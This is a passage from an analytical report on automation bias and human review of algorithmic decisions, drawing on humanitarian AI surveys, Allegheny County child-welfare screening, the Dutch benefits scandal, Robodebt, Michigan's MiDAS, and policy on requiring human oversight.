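| Say their organisation has a formal AI policy | 22% | 23% |

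The last two rows count respondents, not organisations, so an agency with 50 respondents would count 50 times. The Academy's press release, *Global study highlights ‘Shadow AI’ as humanitarian workers outpace organizations* (2025), wrongly presents the 8% figure as the share of organisations that have integrated AI. It also gives 21% instead of 22% for formal policies.

Respondents' opinions changed much more than their organisations did. Differences of one point could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. The 16-point rise in the share who say AI improves decisions is too large to be chance alone, but it may partly reflect who answered. More than 80% of the 2026 respondents were from the Global South, compared with 75% in 2025, and people who had found AI useful may have been more willing to answer another survey about it. Even a real change in opinion would not show that decisions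 had improved, because an aid worker who had stopped noticing a chatbot's mistakes might also say that it helped her decide.

### Using a chatbot and taking advice on who gets aid

Most of this use has little to do with allocation. In 2025, 69% of respondents used commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to write reports, proposals and training materials, but also for translation and email. One respondent dictates her thoughts and has AI turn them into a tidy message. The survey counts her as a regular user, and would count her the same way if she asked AI which villages to help first. It gives no figure for how many people use AI to decide who receives aid, or how often they follow its recommendations.

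Two of its examples come closer. An aid worker in Yemen used AI to make a spreadsheet template that removes duplicate entries from a list of aid recipients, without giving the AI the list itself. The aim was to reach more people by not helping anyone twice. The AI gave no advice about any household, but if the template treated two women with the same name and village as one person, one of them would lose her aid. A colleague checking the list might not know that AI had helped write the rule for finding duplicates.

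The other example is a full decision-support system. A local organisation in Afghanistan built it to predict which women might drop out of its training courses, using their age, education, number of dependants and past attendance. Staff used the analysis to change the timing of activities and provide help such as childcare and transport. The organisation reported a 30% increase in completion rates, but the account includes no mention of a comparison group. It also has no information on whether staff ever disagreed with a prediction, so it provides no evidence about reliance.

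Reluctance to use AI is equally hard to interpret. About 21% of the 2025 respondents rarely or never used it for work, and they were mostly middle and senior managers. Their main concern was data privacy and security. A manager who refuses to upload refugees' health records may think the AI would analyse them well, so her refusal is not necessarily under-reliance.

In 2026, respondents in local organisations were the most frequent daily users of AI, but only 13% reported a formal policy on its use, compared with 39% in UN agencies. In 2025, 64% of all respondents had received little or no AI training from their organisation. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy suggests that people use AI more because it is available and they need the help than because they are convinced it works. That would be another case of reliance without much trust, while aid budgets were falling sharply.

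### Aid workers who fear the loss of judgment

Behl, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Grass is always dark(er) on the other side*, asked more directly about harm. Between October and December 2024, they interviewed 35 people who worked in humanitarian supply chains, most of them Asian and the rest European. They first recruited people they could easily reach, then found others through referrals. Two researchers independently coded some of the transcripts and largely agreed. The last five interviews produced no new themes.

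Behl and colleagues conclude that organisations sometimes follow AI recommendations without enough human scrutiny, especially if they overestimate how objective AI is, and that this displaces people's intuition during a crisis. This is close to a claim of automation bias, but the interviews show only that participants feared it. The published quotations are general opinions. One man said that relying too much on AI could undermine human judgment where empathy or local knowledge matters. Another said that data alone isn't enough to decide who should get scarce aid. Neither quotation describes someone following a recommendation against their better judgment, or what happened to the people affected.

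The questions also pointed towards harm. The study aimed to find the adverse effects of AI, and the title of its interview guide refers to "harmful impacts". The guide asked about benefits too, but a study with this purpose cannot show whether harm is common. One woman, quoted in support of two themes, began by saying "I don't honestly have much idea".

The paper describes its method carelessly in places. It gives the interview length as 30 to 45 minutes and later as 45 to 60. It says that the researchers analysed the interviews without software, then presents word clouds made with software. It also uses the remark about scarce aid as evidence for three of the five themes. These flaws don't make the participants' concerns unreasonable, and several people in the 2025 survey raised the same ones. But the 35 participants' worries about over-reliance should not be counted as cases of it.

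The study also covers under-reliance. Aid workers who doubt a recommendation may delay acting on it or go back to manual methods, which could slow the delivery of aid. Behl and colleagues attribute this to negative beliefs about AI, but again give no example from the interviews. They advise managers to let field staff override AI based on local conditions. This is sensible if staff have information the tool lacks, but the interviews don't show how often they do.

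### Watching the Allegheny hotline

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County. They asked workers to think aloud while using the county's family screening tool. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. They then interviewed each person for about 47 minutes on average.

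The GroupLens study by Cheng and colleagues also includes July 2021 interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The two research teams overlap and describe the same pattern of visits, so these are almost certainly the same 13 people. Agreement between the papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

The two accounts differ on whether screeners made a recommendation before seeing the score. According to GroupLens, screeners using the version of the tool in place until 2018 made a recommendation first and then ran the tool. Kawakami and colleagues describe screeners who used the score to make their recommendation. The procedure may have changed, or the descriptions may simplify what people did. If screeners did make their recommendations first, the county has years of judgments made without the tool to compare with supervisors' final decisions.

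### Reasons for rejecting a score

Workers often disagreed with a score because they knew something about the family. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the records included a child's father. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so workers overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a worrying relative who was visiting the child. The tool had no information about the visit, and workers decided to investigate. A worker quoted by GroupLens thought a ten-year-old prison sentence was irrelevant and read the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse.

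Workers in these examples could point to a fact, but other reasons depended on interpretation. A family's score can rise when people report the family repeatedly, and screeners suspected that some repeated reports came from parents retaliating against each other or from callers who had misunderstood another culture. They may often have been right, but a parent in a bitter dispute can also be telling the truth, and a screener who gets used to discounting such calls could miss a child in danger. That screener's reason would sound as convincing in an interview as the one about the father in jail, but it would be much harder to check.

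Workers also judged cases on different grounds from the tool. The tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home, while supervisors said they considered what the caller alleged and whether the children were currently safe. GroupLens concludes that the tool predicted removal better than workers did, but that workers were trying to achieve something else. Workers would therefore still have overridden the tool in some cases even if its predictions had been better.

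### Reasons for following it

The interviews provide less evidence about why people accept scores. Kawakami and colleagues report that pressures and incentives within the organisation affected reliance, separately from whether workers trusted the technology. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnography of two algorithms at an agency in Wisconsin, also describes staff who used algorithmic decisions under pressure from legislation and their own organisation. Fear of blame may be part of this pressure, as it may have been for the bail judges in Kentucky. In Allegheny County, supervisors had to document their reasons for overriding a mandatory flag, but they still overrode it for 21% of flagged children between 2016 and 2018.

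Workload is another likely reason workers accept the score. The hotline receives so many reports that screeners and supervisors struggle to use each family's records systematically, and a score saves them some of that work. Kawakami and colleagues mention this as background, not as a reason workers gave for accepting a particular score.

Relying on workers' own accounts may explain why there are more stories about rejecting scores than accepting them. Overriding a bad score takes skill and makes a good story. A worker who agreed with the tool because she was tired has less to describe and risks more by admitting it. She may also not remember the case, because nothing about it stood out.

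### Working without knowing the inputs

Many workers had used the tool for years, but most knew very little about how it worked or what data it used. Their training covered how to run it and see the score. The county published detailed documentation online but deliberately gave its own staff little information, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would manipulate the data to get the score they wanted.

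Workers who don't know a tool's inputs can rely on it too much or too little. Suppose a screener thinks a score of 17 is too high because a parent's conviction is ten years old. If the tool counts all convictions equally, she is right to adjust the score. If it already gives old convictions less weight, her adjustment discounts the conviction a second time, and she may dismiss a real risk. A colleague who wrongly assumes that the score accounts for the visiting relative may not adjust it when she should. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, workers knew the inputs.

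The Allegheny workers tried to make sense of the scores themselves. Before running the tool, screeners would sometimes guess the result, or as one put it, "gamble on what this score's gonna be". They also discussed puzzling scores across the open office, although the official procedure assigned each report to one screener and one supervisor. A supervisor described conversations about a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify. An analysis of override records that credits each decision to one or two people would miss this advice from colleagues.

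These methods made workers fairly good at predicting scores, though they were still often surprised. But a worker who can predict a score may not know when it is wrong. For example, a screener could learn that families with long records get high scores without learning whether those families are at greater risk.

### Changing the inputs

Some workers experimented with the tool. To see how much one relative's records affected the score, a worker could run the tool without that person and then again with them included. The tool takes most of its data from saved records, so workers could make only small changes without making the file less accurate. Since 2018, workers have also chosen a category for the allegation, such as neglect or substance abuse by a caregiver, and this category affects the score. It is one of the few places where a screener's own interpretation can change the result.

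Workers could use the same steps to get a particular score. Kawakami and colleagues describe workers who changed the inputs to learn about the tool, not to get around it, but they accept that manipulation is a real concern and cite an ethnographic study of caseworkers by Saxena and colleagues. Manipulation can be hard to tell apart from legitimate changes. Suppose a report scores 19 with the father included, which triggers the mandatory flag, and 16 without him, which does not. A screener leaves him out, and the supervisor decides not to investigate. The screener has corrected a misleading input if the father is in jail and has no contact with the child, but she has hidden a risk to avoid the override procedure if he visits every weekend.

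If the system saves only the final score, the log will show both cases as a 16 with no override. Keeping every run of the tool, with its inputs, would let an auditor find them. But a supervisor who treated every rerun as cheating would also discourage workers who were checking for mistakes. The county could avoid some of this by giving staff an official way to test scores, so that they would have less need to alter a live record to learn how the tool behaves. One screener asked for such a feature, which would let her take something out and see how the score changed.

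To prevent manipulation, the county didn't tell workers what information the tool uses. This seems to have made this problem worse, since workers responded by changing inputs to find out. Disclosing the information would make deliberate manipulation easier, but workers who can run the tool twice can already learn enough to manipulate it.

### When explanations and records disagree

Kawakami and colleagues interviewed Allegheny workers and watched them check scores against other information, which helps explain why workers often departed from wrong scores. But the county had fixed the data fault that caused those wrong scores by the end of 2017, more than three years before the visits, so the researchers did not see how workers had handled them. Four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool.

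Screeners and supervisors said they decided whether to override a score mainly on the details of the allegation and the family's situation, but records from the tool's first years suggest that the mandatory flag changed which families they investigated. Practice may have changed by 2021, or the flag may have influenced workers more than they realised, since they could not observe what they would have decided without it.

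Interviews also cannot show how often workers were wrong. The researchers observed 21 recommendations and decisions made with the tool, far too few to estimate an error rate even if they had known what later happened to the children. Workers' own examples are not a reliable measure either, because people tend to remember the overrides that turned out well, and many that turned out badly go unseen because of selective labels.

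Staff may also hold back what they know. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy interviewed people from international charities and UN agencies, most of whom took part only with a promise of anonymity. Some worried that they were not authorised to discuss AI. People in that position are unlikely to volunteer that they gave one family's place to another because a chatbot misread a spreadsheet.

Asking aid workers about a specific decision would help more than asking whether AI improves their decisions. A survey could ask about the last time a tool recommended who should receive help, what they thought before they saw the recommendation and what they did afterwards. An agency could ask its own staff the same questions about a random sample of cases recent enough for them to remember in detail, including those in which they accepted the advice, and compare their answers with the log.

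## Official inquiries and rules requiring human review

Staff seldom volunteer their mistakes in interviews, but official investigators can demand records and, in some countries, question ministers under oath. Three well-known investigations examined the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, in which benefit systems wrongly accused or charged people on a large scale. All three cases involve public services. The humanitarian material in this section is guidance on how agencies should review AI output, so it doesn't show what they do in practice.

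### The Dutch benefits model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, used a model to choose which applications for housing and childcare benefit its staff should check. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the model worked. It learned from thousands of applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Each month, before payments went out, it gave every new or changed application a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05. Staff received as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time to check.

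These staff saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection. They compared the application with the legal requirements, asked for documents if something looked wrong, and could approve, change or stop the benefit. A high score therefore cannot have swayed them directly, although receiving a file may have made them suspicious. Until October 2018, the childcare model raised the risk score of applicants without Dutch nationality, which the data protection authority later judged discriminatory. Because staff didn't know why they had received a file, they could not object to this.

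The model also affected people before any reviewer opened their files. New applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for months, and people already receiving a benefit waited for any increase they had requested.

Dienst Toeslagen later studied its staff's manual reviews in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). It found that the model had selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and that staff had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. About 5,500 of these people later won official recognition as victims of the scandal. Neither the share of benefits reduced or stopped nor the number of recognized victims shows how often staff were wrong, because the researchers deliberately did not judge whether individual decisions were right.

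Their sample still shows how limited the review could be. It included 100 childcare cases in which staff had stopped the benefit after the model selected the application. Staff had requested information in 92 of them and received no complete reply in 88. They sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88, although the law required a reminder and a waiting period before they stopped a benefit. The ministry also admits that the agency sometimes lost documents. A stopped benefit therefore often reflected missing paperwork, which is weak evidence that the family had no right to the money. The agency used the results of these reviews to retrain the model, so some of these cases may have trained it to rate similar applications as incorrect.

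Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that staff treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. When childcare applicants had not replied completely, staff sent reminders in 71 of the 221 cases selected by the model, but in only 14 of the 197 cases selected because the applicants received large amounts. The agency was investigating itself, though two outside professors checked the work. Its comparison group for housing benefit was also unsuitable. The childcare results suggest that the harshness came from the agency's rules and habits more than from deference to the model, although the model did select people for that treatment.

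The parliamentary inquiry reached a similar view of the wider scandal. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) blames the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. Flawed laws treated small mistakes as fraud, and the prospect of recovering money encouraged agencies to look for fraud where there was none. The inquiry also criticises discriminatory risk profiles and the sharing of unsubstantiated risk scores, but few of these findings concern officials who trusted a computer too much.

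### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid benefits, relied on income averaging. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that this method assumed people earned the same amount all year. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, then studies and receives benefits from January to June. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 for every week of the year, so she appears to have earned money while on benefits and to owe some of those benefits back.

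Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the royal commission into the scheme, one of Australia's most powerful forms of public inquiry, named the removal of "the human element" as a key factor in the harm. The commission described business rules that allowed only a fixed set of actions.

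Tribunal members reviewed some debts afterwards. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. A tribunal could correct an individual debt, but its decision did not stop the department from using the same method on other people.

The commission also blamed officials who had ignored human advice. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that one department warned another in early 2015 that the plan might need a change in the law. The commission found that the proposal later sent to Cabinet was misleading.

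### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, decided whether unemployed people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made many fraud findings without any decision by staff and referred others to an investigator. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports a review of 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 automatic findings and 44% of the 22,589 that had gone to an investigator.

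The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review, covered in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that examined only some of the cases. None of these percentages is the share of people who owed nothing. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud. The distinction still mattered a great deal to those who had paid a fraud penalty.

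The cases that investigators received may have been different to begin with, so the halved error rate may not be due to their review. The agency's May 2017 progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, also suggests that many of the investigators' errors came from agency policy. By then the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. Averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it, so an investigator who accepted the result was following policy.

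Some of these reversals may also have been too generous. The agency reversed a finding based on averaging unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do. In another 15% of reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new that a phone call might have revealed the first time.

Michigan's reviews dealt more with causes than with blame, and the agency's new director said she did not want to blame anyone. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which left the system without information it needed.

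| | Dutch benefits model | Robodebt | MiDAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the system did | Selected applications for checking | Averaged income to calculate debts | Identified fraud and set penalties |
| What a reviewer saw | The application, without the score or the reason for selection | At first, little or nothing before the debt went out | Nothing in automatic cases; the referred case in others |
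| What a reviewer could change | The benefit, under strict rules | A single debt, on appeal | The finding, in referred cases |
| Main causes identified | Harsh law, discrimination, money incentives and weak legal protection | An unlawful method, rigid automation and ignored warnings | Averaged wages, missing data and no proof of intent |

### Over-reliance and the removal of review

In MiDAS's automatic cases, the agency had decided to do without review, so no official received advice to over-rely on. The early version of Robodebt was similar. Dutch staff reviewed every selected application but never saw the score. The Michigan investigators come closest to over-reliance, but the averaging rule better explains most of the known errors.

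Training officials to resist automation bias would therefore have done little in any of the three cases. Someone with power over the system needed to restore review, change the law or abandon the averaging.

Inquiries are also a poor guide to how common each kind of error is. They begin with a failure that harmed many people, who usually know they lost money. A family that misses out on help because a caseworker dismissed a correct score seldom learns of it, so it doesn't complain. Reviews of the Somalia famine did examine good warnings that donors ignored, but only because the deaths were visible.

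The same Michigan agency may later have made the opposite error, under-reliance. It paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims during the pandemic, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency paid up to $8.5B to fraudulent claims*, and had turned off a fraud-detection tool for a time. It is unclear how much the tool would have saved.

### Rules that require a person

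Governments have mostly responded to such failures by requiring human involvement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" human input, which usually means reviewers can disagree with the tool, understand it, and consider all relevant evidence.

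A ban on solely automated decisions would have covered the 40,195 automatic findings in Michigan. It would have had no obvious effect on the Michigan cases that went to investigators, or on the Dutch cases, where a person always made the decision about a family's benefits.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since a warning about typical errors only partly helped the students in Skitka's experiment. The Act also requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

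The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that public authorities, or those acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, stop or reclaim them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The Act would not necessarily prevent another Robodebt. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, which probably include Robodebt's income averaging. The Dutch model, which learned from examples, would be much more likely to count as AI.

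How far the EU AI Act applies to humanitarian work is uncertain. The Act covers organisations based in the EU that use AI, and some outside it if they supply the EU market or people use the system's output there. A charity in Paris that scores households in Chad could therefore come under the Act. But if it distributes private donations, it is probably not acting for a public authority, so the high-risk duties for public benefits may not apply. The Act has no general exemption for international organisations, but UN agencies have legal immunities that would make it hard to enforce against them.

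### Green's case against relying on human review

Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments want to use tools that make mistakes, treat groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances.
2. They justify this by promising that a person will catch the mistakes and consider what the tool leaves out.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. They accept wrong advice, reject right advice, and give more weight to whatever the tool emphasises.
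4. Human review therefore leaves much of the original danger in place.
5. It nevertheless reassures the public, and it lets managers and suppliers blame frontline staff when something goes wrong.

He concludes that governments should stop treating human review as a sufficient safeguard. His clearest example of the fifth step is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after facial recognition software made a false match. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, but he blamed the arrest on sloppy investigators.

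The third premise is the most open to challenge. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and the later Colorado trial found signs that children were safer when teams had a score. Much of his other evidence comes from members of the public doing online tasks. The studies of bail judges support him better, since most judges' overrides made decisions worse.

However, his conclusion requires only that some staff correct their tools' errors and others don't, because an agency then cannot assume that its own staff will. The Colorado result justifies some confidence in that team with that tool, but it is weak evidence about an office where reviewers cannot access the original records.

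Green proposes that agencies test human review before they depend on it, and he would presume that review does not work until an agency has evidence that it does. Agencies would begin with experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who would use the tool, and keep monitoring those staff after launch. They would also have to publish their justification and get democratic approval.

That presumption could keep out useful tools. Colorado's main evidence of benefit was a fall in hospital visits, which no laboratory test could have shown. Adding a small randomised trial in live work after the laboratory tests seems sensible. Agencies should also hold their existing procedures to the same standard, since staff in the Netherlands were no gentler with families they had selected without the model.

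Green also objects that good review may make an unjust tool look acceptable, and testing cannot resolve this objection. Even if Dutch reviewers had decided every selected application correctly, the nationality indicator would still have made applicants without Dutch nationality more likely to wait for their money.

### What a reviewer needs

In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) cites a warning that people may "rubber stamp" automated decisions when they lack the time, context or skills to do otherwise. This suggests that reviewers need all three to review decisions meaningfully.

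The reviewer needs time to examine a decision before it does harm, because an appeal two years later may cancel a debt but can't undo two years of repayments. She needs the original evidence, the reason for the tool's advice and, where possible, the person's own account. She also needs the authority to change the result without unusual effort or risk to herself. If the same mistake keeps recurring, she must be able to get someone to suspend the rule behind it. Neither Michigan's investigators nor Australia's tribunals seem to have managed this.

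Even then, the agency has to check whether the review works. It should re-examine a random sample of cases where reviewers accepted the AI's advice, as well as cases where they overrode it. It could also plant errors in closed files to test whether reviewers catch them.

### The 2026 humanitarian guide

In May 2026, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space published *AI & human-in-the-loop in the humanitarian sector*, a short guide for aid workers. It advises agencies to decide in advance where human review must happen, choose reviewers with suitable knowledge and authority, and make overrides easy. It also advises them to record every override, name a person accountable for each decision, and let affected people contest it. The guide warns about automation bias and tells agencies to train staff to question AI output. It is written for beginners and offers no evidence that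 following its advice improves decisions.

The guide ends with 11 questions to ask before acting on an AI output. Suppose a field officer has a ranked list of households for emergency cash. The table gives an estimate of what she would need to answer each question properly.

| Question | Time | Information | Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did people define the framework for this output? | Once per tool | The agency's rules for its use | To set those rules |
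| Has someone verified it against trusted sources? | Minutes or hours per household | A source the tool did not use | To delay the list |
| Does it reflect local context? | A meeting in each village | People who know the families | To change the list |
| Could it harm the people it should help? | A careful look at who is missing | The likely effects of exclusion | To stop the payment |
| Is it safe to share with decision-makers? | Minutes per list | The personal data it contains | To remove data |
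| Who trained the model, and on what data? | Once per version | The supplier's records | To refuse the tool |
| Does it show real need or a gap in the data? | Possibly a new survey | Households absent from the data | To pay for the survey |
| Can an affected person challenge it? | Staff time for every complaint | The reasons for the decision | To reverse it and find the money |
| Does it compromise neutrality or independence? | Once, then after political changes | Who owns the tool and sees its data | To end the contract |
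| Is a person accountable? | Minutes | Who controls the tool | To assign responsibility |
| What happens when the AI is wrong? | Planning before launch | Likely errors and their effects | To stop the tool and repair harm |

The officer could answer perhaps four or five of these questions herself. Managers should settle most of the others before they buy or launch the tool. If an agency gives her all 11 questions with every list, she will probably tick the ones she can't answer, and the completed form will look like evidence of careful review.

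The guide also says that checking a finding always takes less time than acting on a flawed one would waste, but this isn't true for every household on a long list. Suppose a check costs $5 in staff time and finds a mistake in 2% of cases, and each correction is worth $100 to the people affected. The average benefit is $2 per check, so checking everyone wastes money that could have gone to families. In a village with poor records, where 10% of cases are wrong, the average benefit is $10 and the check is worthwhile.

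Delay also does harm. Calling 3,000 households for 15 minutes each would take five full-time staff nearly four weeks. In the Bangladesh flood trial, more than half of the households received their money three days after the trigger. In an emergency like that, an agency would do better to check households close to the cut-off, households with old or incomplete records, and a random sample of the rest.

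Two of the guide's other recommendations can conflict: that overrides should be easy, and that staff should document every override but not every acceptance. If documenting an override takes ten minutes and accepting the AI's advice takes a click, a tired officer has a reason to accept. Requiring a brief reason for a random sample of both overrides and acceptances instead would remove most of that incentive and help the agency see whether the officer's acceptances were any better than her overrides.

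The agency also needs to take care in choosing whom to name as accountable. If it names the field officer, she may follow the tool's list to protect herself, as judges in Kentucky may have done with the recommendations they received. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for how she checked the list, and to hold a manager who can suspend the tool responsible for the decision to use it.
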